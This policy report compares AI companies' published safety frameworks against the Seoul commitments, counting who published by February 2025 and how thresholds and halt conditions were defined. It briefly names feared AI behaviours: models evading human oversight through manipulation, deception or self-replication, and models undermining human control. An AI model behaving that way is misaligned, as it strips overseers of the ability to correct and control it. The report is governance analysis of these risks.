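# Did AI companies publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul by February 2025?

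## What the companies promised in May 2024, and what would count as keeping the promise

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies about the severe harm their most advanced models might do. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories promised to develop these models responsibly and to publish, by the next summit, a safety framework, which is a company's policy for managing severe risks. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so that was the deadline.

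Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024, according to the UK government's same-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian and Mistral AI is French. Naver and Samsung Electronics are from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai is from China. Four more companies (Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA) signed just before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported.

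The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies. The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this standard rises as the best models improve, a company's models can stop being covered when its rivals move ahead.

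### Safety frameworks, thresholds and risk tolerance

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit, and the first company policy of this kind followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three of the original sixteen companies already had detailed safety frameworks when they signed, according to the 2024 edition of the same survey: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides a framework's contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance (roughly, who decides and who checks).

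Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. The company describes in advance an ability that a model might develop, called a capability threshold, and then tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must add stronger mitigations, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). If the company has no adequate mitigations, it must stop. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

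A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept. A capability threshold doesn't specify this, because it describes only the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want companies to express risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. To take an invented example, a company might accept a chance of at most one in 100,000 a year that a model contributes to an attack with a thousand deaths. The researchers want the tolerance in writing for two reasons. A company with no stated tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders will struggle to examine it. A written figure also lets people see when the company later relaxes its standards.

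Such figures are hard to produce, though. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that limits stated directly as risk are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using both. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, use that decision to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do with a particular model.

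In Seoul, each company promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk, the point at which a severe risk would be unacceptable unless adequately mitigated. A note at the end of the commitments allows companies to define that threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or other relevant factors. A company can therefore keep this promise without setting a numerical risk tolerance, though some reviewers consider one good practice.

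### The eight paragraphs

The numbered promises fall under three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What a reader can look for in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, with regard to safeguards and to outside evaluations | A description of the tests and their timing |
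| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models come to them | The thresholds, the reasons for them, and examples |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds | Safety and security measures, including protection of unreleased weights |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold | A process for a breach, and a halt condition |
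| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and to heed new science and standards | Little beyond a plan for reviewing whether mitigations still work |
| VI | To keep to paragraphs I to V | Roles, responsibilities and resources |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out I to VI, within limits | Plans for publishing results |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence | A statement about outside involvement, even if the answer is none |

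The companies also affirmed a list of existing practices, which appears before these paragraphs. It includes red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. These practices have no deadline, so a company that does all of them but has no policy on severe risks has still not delivered what was due by February 2025.

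### Paragraph II: where the line is

Paragraphs III and IV both refer to the thresholds in paragraph II, so a company that sets no thresholds has no level its mitigations must keep risk below and no point at which it must stop.

The companies "will" set out thresholds and assess whether their models have breached them, but the requirements for the thresholds themselves are worded less firmly. The thresholds "should" draw on input from trusted actors, including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, and "should" fit the international agreements to which that government is a party. They "should" also come with an explanation of how the company arrived at them and specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. This wording seems a weak basis for claiming that thresholds without an explanation or examples satisfy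 paragraph II. None of the text is legally binding, so the difference between "will" and "should" matters little, and outsiders need the explanation and examples to judge whether a threshold means anything.

The closing note adds a condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A promise never to release a model with unacceptable risks fails this condition, because no test result could show that a given model had crossed the threshold. A threshold at which a biology student could make a known pathogen with the model's help is much easier to assess, because testers can design an experiment around it.

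The commitments do not define a "severe" risk. A day later, 27 nations and the European Union gave some examples in a ministerial statement, described in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They pointed to models that could help non-state groups towards chemical or biological weapons, and to models that could evade human oversight by manipulation and deception or by replicating themselves. But the statement placed no duty on companies, and China, home of Zhipu.ai, did not sign it. Just before the Paris summit, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observed in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that there was still no common definition or scale for intolerable risk. Their own definition extends well beyond weapons to harms such as economic loss and damage to human rights. Companies therefore had wide freedom to choose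 which risks to cover, though a framework that ignored both of the governments' examples would need a good explanation.

### Paragraph IV: what happens at the line

Under paragraph IV, each company sets out an explicit process for a model whose risks reach or exceed a threshold. The company may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, singled out this halt condition for praise in the UK government's press release.

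The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, reads the paragraph in much the same way. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* treats it as "a key requirement" of the Seoul commitments that a firm without effective safeguards take "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. Restricting development is a slightly weaker requirement than not developing at all.

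Paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment, so a company that commits only to halting deployment leaves part of the promise unkept. METR treats the two as separate elements, and a company can easily promise one without the other. Halting development matters because thieves can steal a model that was never released, and the company's own staff can use it.

The other detail is that adding filters cannot bring a model back below a capability threshold. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, filters that catch nearly all dangerous requests make misuse less likely, but the model still has the underlying ability. A company that defines its threshold by capability therefore needs another standard for deciding when its safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection that they must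 reach once the sign appears, and to pause if they cannot reach it. The only such standard in the Seoul commitments is the word "adequately", and each company decides for itself what is adequate.

### What was due in Paris, and what has no end date

The companies set a deadline for only one act. They would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France to demonstrate how they had met the commitments. The UK government took this to include the thresholds, since it wrote in its press release that the companies would release them before the summit. The law firm Freshfields gave its clients the same account in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). On this reading, a company that published its framework on time but only promised to define thresholds later would have partly missed the deadline.

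The exact deadline is slightly uncertain. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives it as the summit itself, on 10 and 11 February, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) wrote of frameworks "before" the summit in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. A deadline of 10 February, the opening day, fits both.

The rest of the promise applies for as long as a company builds frontier models. It has to assess each new model, follow its own framework, keep investing in better methods and tell the public how all this is going. A company could publish an excellent framework by February 2025 and break these commitments a year later. The evidence that it has kept them therefore has to come from later test results, model cards (documents published with a model that report its tests, abilities and limits) and what the company does when a model comes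 close to a threshold.

### No referee

The signatories named no body to check on them and agreed no penalty. Four large developers had made an earlier commitment at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their models to government testers before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When the magazine asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Despite his praise, Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them.

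*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the pledges American companies made to the White House in 2023 and found that they were vaguely worded and had no mechanism for monitoring. The Seoul commitments also lack a monitoring mechanism, and some of their wording is vague. But they commit companies to publishing a document by a set date, and anyone can check whether that document exists.

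British ministers did not go on to judge whether the companies had kept their promises. In January 2025 the government told Parliament that it intended to build on the Seoul commitments by introducing binding requirements for the handful of companies with the most powerful models (UK Parliament, 2025). In July a member of parliament asked what it was doing to make the signatories keep their commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected them to do so and that the AI Security Institute was in discussion with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science and technology committee was still asking whether voluntary commitments were sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Stelling and colleagues describe how California and the European Union have included safety frameworks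 in their own rules, but those rules have separate criteria and do not enforce the Seoul commitments.

### Questions the wording leaves open

No official body judges who kept the promise, so every count depends on the rules of whoever does the counting. A policy from before May 2024 counts, because the UK government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". But an early policy still has to contain everything in the eight paragraphs. The first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not, since the companies wrote them before the Seoul text existed.

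Drafts are harder to judge. In March 2025, METR (2025) listed xAI's risk management framework among twelve existing policies, with the word "draft" in brackets. That is defensible, because xAI had made the document public and outsiders could criticise it. But in a draft, a company sets out what it is considering, whereas the signatories had promised to show what they had done. It is probably fairest to record a draft as a draft and count it as delivered once the company adopts it.

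The named organisations all promised to publish a framework, with no exception for those that may never have had a frontier model. A company well behind the leaders could say that the commitments concern only models that match the most advanced, so it has nothing to assess and owes nothing. But a framework is largely a plan for models that do not exist yet. The UK institute seems to have taken the same view. When it invited signatories and researchers to a conference in November 2024, it asked what help companies "yet to produce a frontier AI system and/or a safety framework" would need, and did not suggest that they were exempt. METR has drafted a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers. A company behind the frontier could have kept the promise with a short document explaining why its current models fell below the frontier and what it would do before building one that reached it.

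Some companies published documents on a different subject. On 7 February 2025 IBM released *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), an account of its existing AI governance, which IBM says "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It contains no threshold or halt condition. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists both companies separately from those with a framework. That is correct at least for IBM, because the companies had promised a document focused on severe risks and IBM's is a general description of responsible practice.

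Two clauses loosen the duty further. The first lets a company change its approach as the science develops, if it explains why in a public update. A company may therefore weaken a threshold only if it publicly gives its reasons. This clause covers how a company meets the commitments, and is hard to read as permission to publish late or not at all. The second clause, in paragraph VII, lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself makes that judgment. It should still give the details to trusted actors such as its home government, but the public cannot tell whether it has. The second clause is a reasonable ground for withholding, say, the exact questions in a bioweapons test, but would be a poor one for publishing no thresholds.

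### A checklist for any signatory

These six tests follow from the text and can be applied to any of the original sixteen:

1. **Published on time.** The company had a framework in public view by 10 February 2025. An earlier policy passes, and a draft goes down as a draft.
2. **Covers severe risks of frontier models.** The document deals with harms on the scale of the governments' examples, and with the company's most capable models, present or planned.
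3. **Sets thresholds, with reasons and examples.** A tester could tell whether a model had crossed them, and the company explains how it chose them.
4. **States what happens on a breach.** The company describes the steps it will take when a model reaches a threshold, and how it will decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on.
5. **Includes a halt condition.** The company commits to stop both development and deployment if its mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold.
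6. **Assigns responsibility.** The framework identifies the people or committees who assess the risks, take the decisions and make sure that the company follows its own policy.

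## Who had published a framework when the Paris summit opened

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, six of the original sixteen companies had certainly published a finished safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver, Meta and G42. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs at about the same time, but the exact dates are hard to establish. xAI had published only a draft. Cohere announced its framework a day late, on 11 February. IBM and Samsung Electronics published documents about something else, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai appear to have published no framework.

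The number of companies that had published a framework ranges from six to fourteen, depending on whether the count includes drafts, general statements on responsible AI, and companies that joined late.

### Five early policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met the deadline because they already had policies when they signed. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its policy in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

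Only nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues say published frameworks "following" the Seoul summit did so after it. The other three had published theirs earlier. Two of the nine did not join the commitments until February 2025.

Naver and Magic published their frameworks in the summer of 2024. Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine. Its AI Safety Framework covers loss of control over AI systems and misuse, for example to make biochemical weapons, according to METR's summary. Magic is a Californian start-up that builds AI for writing software. Its AGI Readiness Policy covers cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, automated AI research and models that copy themselves. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Magic published its policy before it signed the Seoul commitments.

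Thirteen companies had signed in May 2024 without a policy of their own. At the end of January 2025, Naver was still the only one of the thirteen to have published a framework.

### The San Francisco conference

The British government tried to help the other companies. In September 2024 it announced a November conference where AI developers would discuss how to carry out their promises, according to its *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the talks would help companies see which parts of their safety plans to strengthen.

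The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) organised the event with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November, less than twelve weeks before the deadline. It was invitation-only, with room for about a hundred people from the signatory companies and research organisations. The institute invited signatories to bring their current or draft frameworks, "or parts thereof", for comment. Showing a draft there did not count as publishing it, but a company that was stuck could get expert advice on its draft.

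The organisers were still asking whether thresholds should depend only on a model's capabilities, who should set them "and why", how to check that a threshold was adequate, and how much different security measures would cost. No settled template existed, as a company that had not yet written a framework could fairly point out. Anthropic and OpenAI had nonetheless published theirs a year earlier, and Naver, a much smaller developer, had also published one.

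Written guidance arrived late. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a summary by the institute's researchers of current thinking on how to write a framework, came out in 2025, so companies had it for at most six weeks before the summit. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' trade body, published a brief on thresholds on 7 February, three days before the deadline, according to its *Safety Frameworks Workstream*. Both documents were more useful to companies revising a framework than to those writing their first.

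### The rush before Paris

Most of the missing documents came out in February, many of them within days of the summit.

AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates Meta's framework to 3 February. Despite the version number, this is the document Meta published for the summit.

Google's document of 4 February revised a framework it had published nine months earlier, so a count that uses the February date makes the company look slower than it was. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company had already used the first version to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. The new version recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability and added a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control.

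G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, announced its framework on 6 February. G42 (2025) presented it as part of its commitment to the Seoul text and credited METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, with helping to shape it. Both organisations also review frameworks. METR counts and compares them, and SaferAI's researchers (Stelling and colleagues) later scored G42's. Neither reviewer was therefore fully independent of G42's framework, though this is no reason to doubt the date.

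On 7 February IBM released its account of its AI governance, and the UK government added the four late joiners to its list. The same day, as MLex noted, the OECD opened an online tool through which developers can report on their safety work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported it. The tool belongs to a different voluntary code, drawn up by the G7, so a report filed there does not count as a Seoul framework.

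Amazon probably met the deadline by a few hours. The copy of its Frontier Model Safety Framework that METR links to has "2-7-final-2-9" in its file name. If those are dates, as seems likely, Amazon had a version on 7 February and a final text on 9 February, the day before the summit. However, the file name doesn't show when the framework became public.

It is unclear whether Microsoft met the deadline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is labelled only "Version 1 (February 2025)". In a later policy paper, Microsoft wrote that it had announced the framework "during the Paris AI Action Summit". That would mean 10 or 11 February, though the phrase may refer loosely to the whole week around the summit. An announcement on the 11th would have missed the deadline by one day, which would matter little.

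Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February, the second day of the summit (Cohere, 2025). The document is version 1.0, which Cohere describes as "the first published version", and it is dated only by month. Cohere could have put the file online before announcing it, but without evidence of that, this report uses 11 February as the publication date.

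Of the companies' publication dates, that of NVIDIA, the chip designer, is the least certain. Its Frontier AI Risk Assessment was public by the time METR compiled its list in March 2025, but it is unclear whether it was public on 10 February.

This bunching suggests that the deadline worked, at least in getting documents written. Of the ten original signatories with a framework, six first published it in the month it was due, and it is unlikely that so many companies would have chosen the same fortnight without a summit at the end of it. Microsoft traces the "genesis" of its framework to the Seoul commitments, and G42, Cohere and IBM all mention them in their announcements. But outsiders had almost no time to read the new documents before governments and companies met in Paris, so any criticism had to come afterwards.

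### The twenty companies

In the table, "none" means METR had found no framework from the company by March 2025. The last column shows only the result of the publication test, which a company can pass with a weak document.

| Company | Document | First published | Form | Status on 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original sixteen** | | | | |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025; final text apparently 9 February | Final | Probably on time |
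| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Final | On time |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 | Final | One day late |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024; revised 4 February 2025 | Final | On time |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Final | On time |
| IBM | Trustworthy AI at scale | 7 February 2025 | General governance document | No framework |
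| Inflection AI | None | – | – | No framework |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Final | On time |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025; day uncertain | Final | On time or one day late |
| Mistral AI | None | – | – | No framework |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Summer 2024 | Final | On time |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | "Beta", but in use | On time |
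| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | February 2025; day uncertain | Document on consumer devices | No framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | No framework |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | 10 February 2025 | Draft | Draft only |
| Zhipu.ai | None | – | – | No framework |
| **Late joiners** | | | | |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Summer 2024 | Final | On time |
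| MiniMax | None | – | – | No framework |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Final | Uncertain |
| 01.AI | None | – | – | No framework |

METR could have missed a document, perhaps one that exists only in Chinese. But a company that wanted credit for keeping its promise had strong reason to make the evidence easy to find, and METR still listed the same twelve publishers in December 2025.

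Seven of the nine American companies in the original group had published a framework or a draft by the end of the summit, if Amazon's file name is a fair guide. Only three of the other seven (Cohere, Naver and G42) had done so, and none of the three Chinese companies on the enlarged list had. The American group includes the three companies with the earliest policies and several of the richest companies in the world, so nationality may have mattered less than money, staff and how close a company was to the frontier.

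### Why xAI's document was only a draft

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted a document on time, and its table row could easily have read "on time". The file name gives the date 10 February. Every page carries the word "draft".

The document could reasonably be counted anyway, because it dealt with the right subject. xAI (2025) said it would focus on requests that carried a real risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It named tests it might use on its Grok models, including one on practical virology and one on hacking. Some companies with finished frameworks gave outsiders less usable information.

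But xAI had not yet decided to do most of this. It expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every version of Grok that was already public or being built. For each test of dangerous knowledge, xAI wrote the limit as "X%", followed by an example figure, and said it intended to set the real thresholds in a future version. It also wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's results fell within the stated thresholds, a rule nobody could apply until those thresholds were set. It described its plans for dealing with loss of control as "not yet fully developed".

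OpenAI's policy was also labeled provisional, since the version in force in February 2025 was still the 2023 "beta". But OpenAI was using it. METR notes that the company had rated two of its models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as "medium" risk under the policy for help with biological threats. A company that rates its released models under a policy has adopted that policy, even if it calls the policy a beta. xAI had made no comparable commitment, so it seems right to treat the two documents differently.

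xAI promised an updated version within three months. Ten days after the first draft xAI produced another file, dated 20 February, which was still marked as a draft and still described itself as the first one. This is the copy METR linked to in March, and anyone who checks only METR's link could wrongly conclude that xAI missed the summit by ten days. The version without the draft label, from xAI, is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the summit.

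### What IBM and Samsung published

IBM and Samsung each released a document in February 2025 with "safety" and "framework" in its title or subtitle. METR described both in a footnote as "similar documents" written in response to the Seoul commitments, but did not include IBM or Samsung among the twelve companies it counted as having published frameworks.

IBM published a web article about how it governs AI in general. The most concrete part summarizes an October 2024 guide to the responsible use of Granite, IBM's family of language models. The guide has four steps: preparing the data, training the model, testing it for vulnerabilities, and improving it in response to feedback. Much of the rest of the article lists partnerships, open-source tools and research projects, including standards for recording where data came from and methods for reducing bias. This is sensible work for a company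 that sells AI to banks and hospitals, but the article doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, models that escape human control, or any other harm on that scale. IBM also didn't argue that its models fall short of the frontier.

Samsung Electronics' five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. The company describes checking its training data and using public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias and truthfulness. A red team also attacks the models in a separate test environment to find security flaws, which developers have to fix before a re-assessment. Samsung's account of its process is more specific than IBM's, but the risks it names are to users' privacy and the reliability of its products. A model small enough to run on a phone or a television is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Samsung's promise also covered any frontier model it might build,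 and the framework does not address those.

Samsung signed two pledges in Seoul. The first was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, which set the Paris deadline. The second was a business pledge that South Korea's science minister announced the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. IBM, Naver, OpenAI, Google and several Korean telecoms companies also signed the business pledge, whose promises include closer cooperation with AI safety institutes and measures to identify AI-generated content. In *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, Samsung Electronics writes that it fulfilled the business pledge by announcing its framework in February 2025, and does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung may have confused the two names, but if its statement is accurate, the company never presented the framework as fulfilling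 the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

So neither document should count as a safety framework for severe risks. Cohere's document is a borderline case. Cohere's announcement said it was "not focused on speculative risks", and METR's summary of the harms it covers lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Those harms are serious, but they are mostly not what the governments in Seoul had in mind. METR still includes Cohere, and notes that Cohere's framework concentrates on risks to business customers. The best argument for including it is that Cohere explicitly presented the document as a framework for its frontier models, with a process for identifying risks that arise from a model's capabilities. A stricter reader could leave it out and count nine publishers among the original sixteen instead of ten.

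### Were the late joiners late?

Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA joined the list of signatories on Friday 7 February, three days before the summit opened. MLex asked the UK's technology ministry about the additions and got no reply, so there is no official statement on whether the same deadline applied to these four companies.

Read literally, the deadline applied to the four companies, because the text they signed called for a framework by the Paris summit, and they could tell how soon that was. A company could also write its policy before signing, as Magic did. The four may also have agreed to join some weeks before the government updated its web page.

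It would be unfair to judge MiniMax and 01.AI like Mistral AI, which had almost nine months to publish a framework. On the public record, the two Chinese companies had only a weekend, which is too short to write a serious policy on catastrophic risk. A fair entry for them on 10 February is "no framework yet", without the suggestion of a broken promise. Short notice would not excuse a company that joined in February 2025 and still had no framework that December.

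If MiniMax and 01.AI don't count as failures because they joined so late, the frameworks from Magic and NVIDIA, which also joined later, shouldn't improve the record of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024. The clearest measure of the Seoul promise is therefore the record of those sixteen alone.

### The count under different rules

Each row of this table adds one group of documents to the row above.

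| What counts | Original sixteen | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Finished frameworks certainly public by 10 February | 6 | 7 |
| Adding finished frameworks whose exact day is uncertain (Amazon and Microsoft, and NVIDIA among the twenty) | 8 | 10 |
| Adding xAI's draft | 9 | 11 |
| Adding Cohere's framework, announced on 11 February | 10 | 12 |
| Adding the IBM and Samsung documents | 12 | 14 |

METR and SaferAI both count twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. At most eight of those ten met the 10 February deadline with a finished framework. xAI had only a draft by then, and Cohere published a day late. It is reasonable to say that ten of the sixteen had published something relevant by the close of the summit, if a draft counts.

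Cohere published on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, which made hardly any difference to safety. Whether a policy is a draft or finished matters more, because employees and outsiders can hold a company to a policy it has adopted. The largest gap by far is between the ten companies with a framework of some kind and the six without one.

Two different groups of six companies can be counted as lacking a framework. Among the original sixteen signatories, the six are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, IBM and Samsung. Stelling and colleagues also name six missing companies, but they start from all twenty signatories and count IBM and Samsung neither as publishers nor as missing. Their six are the first four companies above, which published nothing, plus MiniMax and 01.AI. Starting from all twenty and treating IBM and Samsung as failures gives eight. The counts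 are based on the same facts about what each company did, but differ in which companies they include and how they classify a general governance document.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, used a stricter measure. It checked whether each of the original sixteen companies had fulfilled every part of its promise. On 19 February The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen had fallen short in some way, including Meta, which had published its framework a week before the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the result as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. The figure of ten companies that published, given elsewhere, includes companies whether or not they met the other commitments.

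### The claim that twelve of sixteen had published by December 2024

*Seoul Declaration on AI Safety*, an article in the online AI risk reference Longterm Wiki, wrongly states that twelve of the sixteen signatories had published frameworks by December 2024, a compliance rate of 75%.

The figure of twelve appears to come from METR, which the article cites. METR's count includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not signatories in 2024. It also includes Meta, G42, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and Cohere, whose frameworks came out only in February 2025. The article therefore gives a count drawn from a list of twenty companies as a share of sixteen, and dates it at least a month too early.

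The article's total doesn't match its own company table either. The table marks thirteen of the sixteen companies as having published after Seoul, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, although METR found no framework from either. Counting xAI's draft, Cohere's late announcement and the documents from IBM and Samsung gives twelve of sixteen, but only for February 2025 and only under the loosest rule in the table above. In December 2024, four of the original sixteen companies (25%) had a published framework, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver.

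## How many frameworks defined a level of intolerable risk

When the Paris summit opened, at most seven of the original sixteen companies had a finished framework with a capability threshold. Of these, only Meta based its thresholds on outcomes it wanted to prevent. None said how severe a harm it would accept and at what probability. The three counts differ because paragraph II, in which the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, can be read in different ways.

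| What counts as defining intolerable risk | Original sixteen, 10 February 2025 | All twelve publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Any capability threshold | 7, or 8 with xAI's draft | 8, or 9 with xAI's draft |
| Named outcomes that the company will not accept | 1, or 2 with xAI's draft | 1, or 2 with xAI's draft |
| A severity of harm and a probability | 0 | 0 |

### Any capability threshold will do

On the loosest reading, a company keeps the promise if it describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found such a description in nine of the twelve published frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It found none in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

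The December comparison doesn't show which companies had defined thresholds by the deadline, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had since issued new versions of their frameworks. METR's March 2025 edition is much closer to the deadline and lists the same nine companies. That seems right for eight of them, but xAI's draft had an "X" in place of each threshold, so xAI had not defined any by February. Its final version, which METR quoted in December, said the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

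Excluding xAI leaves eight frameworks, and also excluding Magic, which joined late, leaves seven. Amazon's and Microsoft's publication dates are uncertain, so only five of the seven were certainly public when the summit opened.

A tick in METR's table means a company has at least one threshold, but the company may have none for some severe risks. All seven companies covered biological weapons. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. It promised to keep assessing that risk and perhaps set a threshold later, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. Only OpenAI and Google had a threshold for models that might escape human control, a danger the governments had singled out in Seoul. In its press release, G42 announced thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks" as well as for biology and cybersecurity, but its framework lists only those for biology and cybersecurity. On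 its website, G42 calls autonomous operation a potential future addition.

### Why such a threshold is not yet a limit on risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how companies use capability thresholds to decide when they need more tests or safeguards and when to pause. These thresholds do not set a limit on the risk that may remain after those steps.

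An invented example shows the gap. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and releasing it without safeguards adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Multiplying severity by probability gives 100 extra expected deaths a year. Suppose also that filters reduce the added chance in proportion to the share of attempts they stop.

| Invented model | Safeguards | Added yearly chance of attack | Expected deaths a year |
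|---|---|---|---|
| A, above the threshold | None | 1% | 100 |
| B, above the threshold | Filters stop 90% of attempts | 0.1% | 10 |
| C, above the threshold | Filters stop 99.9% of attempts | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| D, just below the threshold | None | 0.05% | 5 |

A company willing to accept one expected death a year could release only model C. But A, B and C have all crossed the same capability threshold, and a company that knows only this can't tell whether B's filters are good enough. Model D is fifty times as dangerous as C but hasn't crossed the threshold.

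Multiplying severity by probability can also give the same result for different risks. Ten expected deaths a year could mean a 0.1% chance each year of 10,000 deaths, or ten deaths every year for certain. Most people would treat these as different problems, which is a good reason to state severity and probability separately.

Several companies had partly closed the gap by describing how good their safeguards had to be. Anthropic's testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. G42 described four levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand state-backed attackers. OpenAI and Microsoft rescored each model after adding mitigations and would deploy it only if it scored "medium" or lower.

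That ceiling shows some of the risk the two companies would tolerate. Microsoft still rates a model "medium" if it gives a person with a doctorate some help towards a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they gave experts similar help. Both companies had therefore accepted some added risk, which they described in words without estimating how many attacks or deaths it might cause.

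### The biological-weapons thresholds compared

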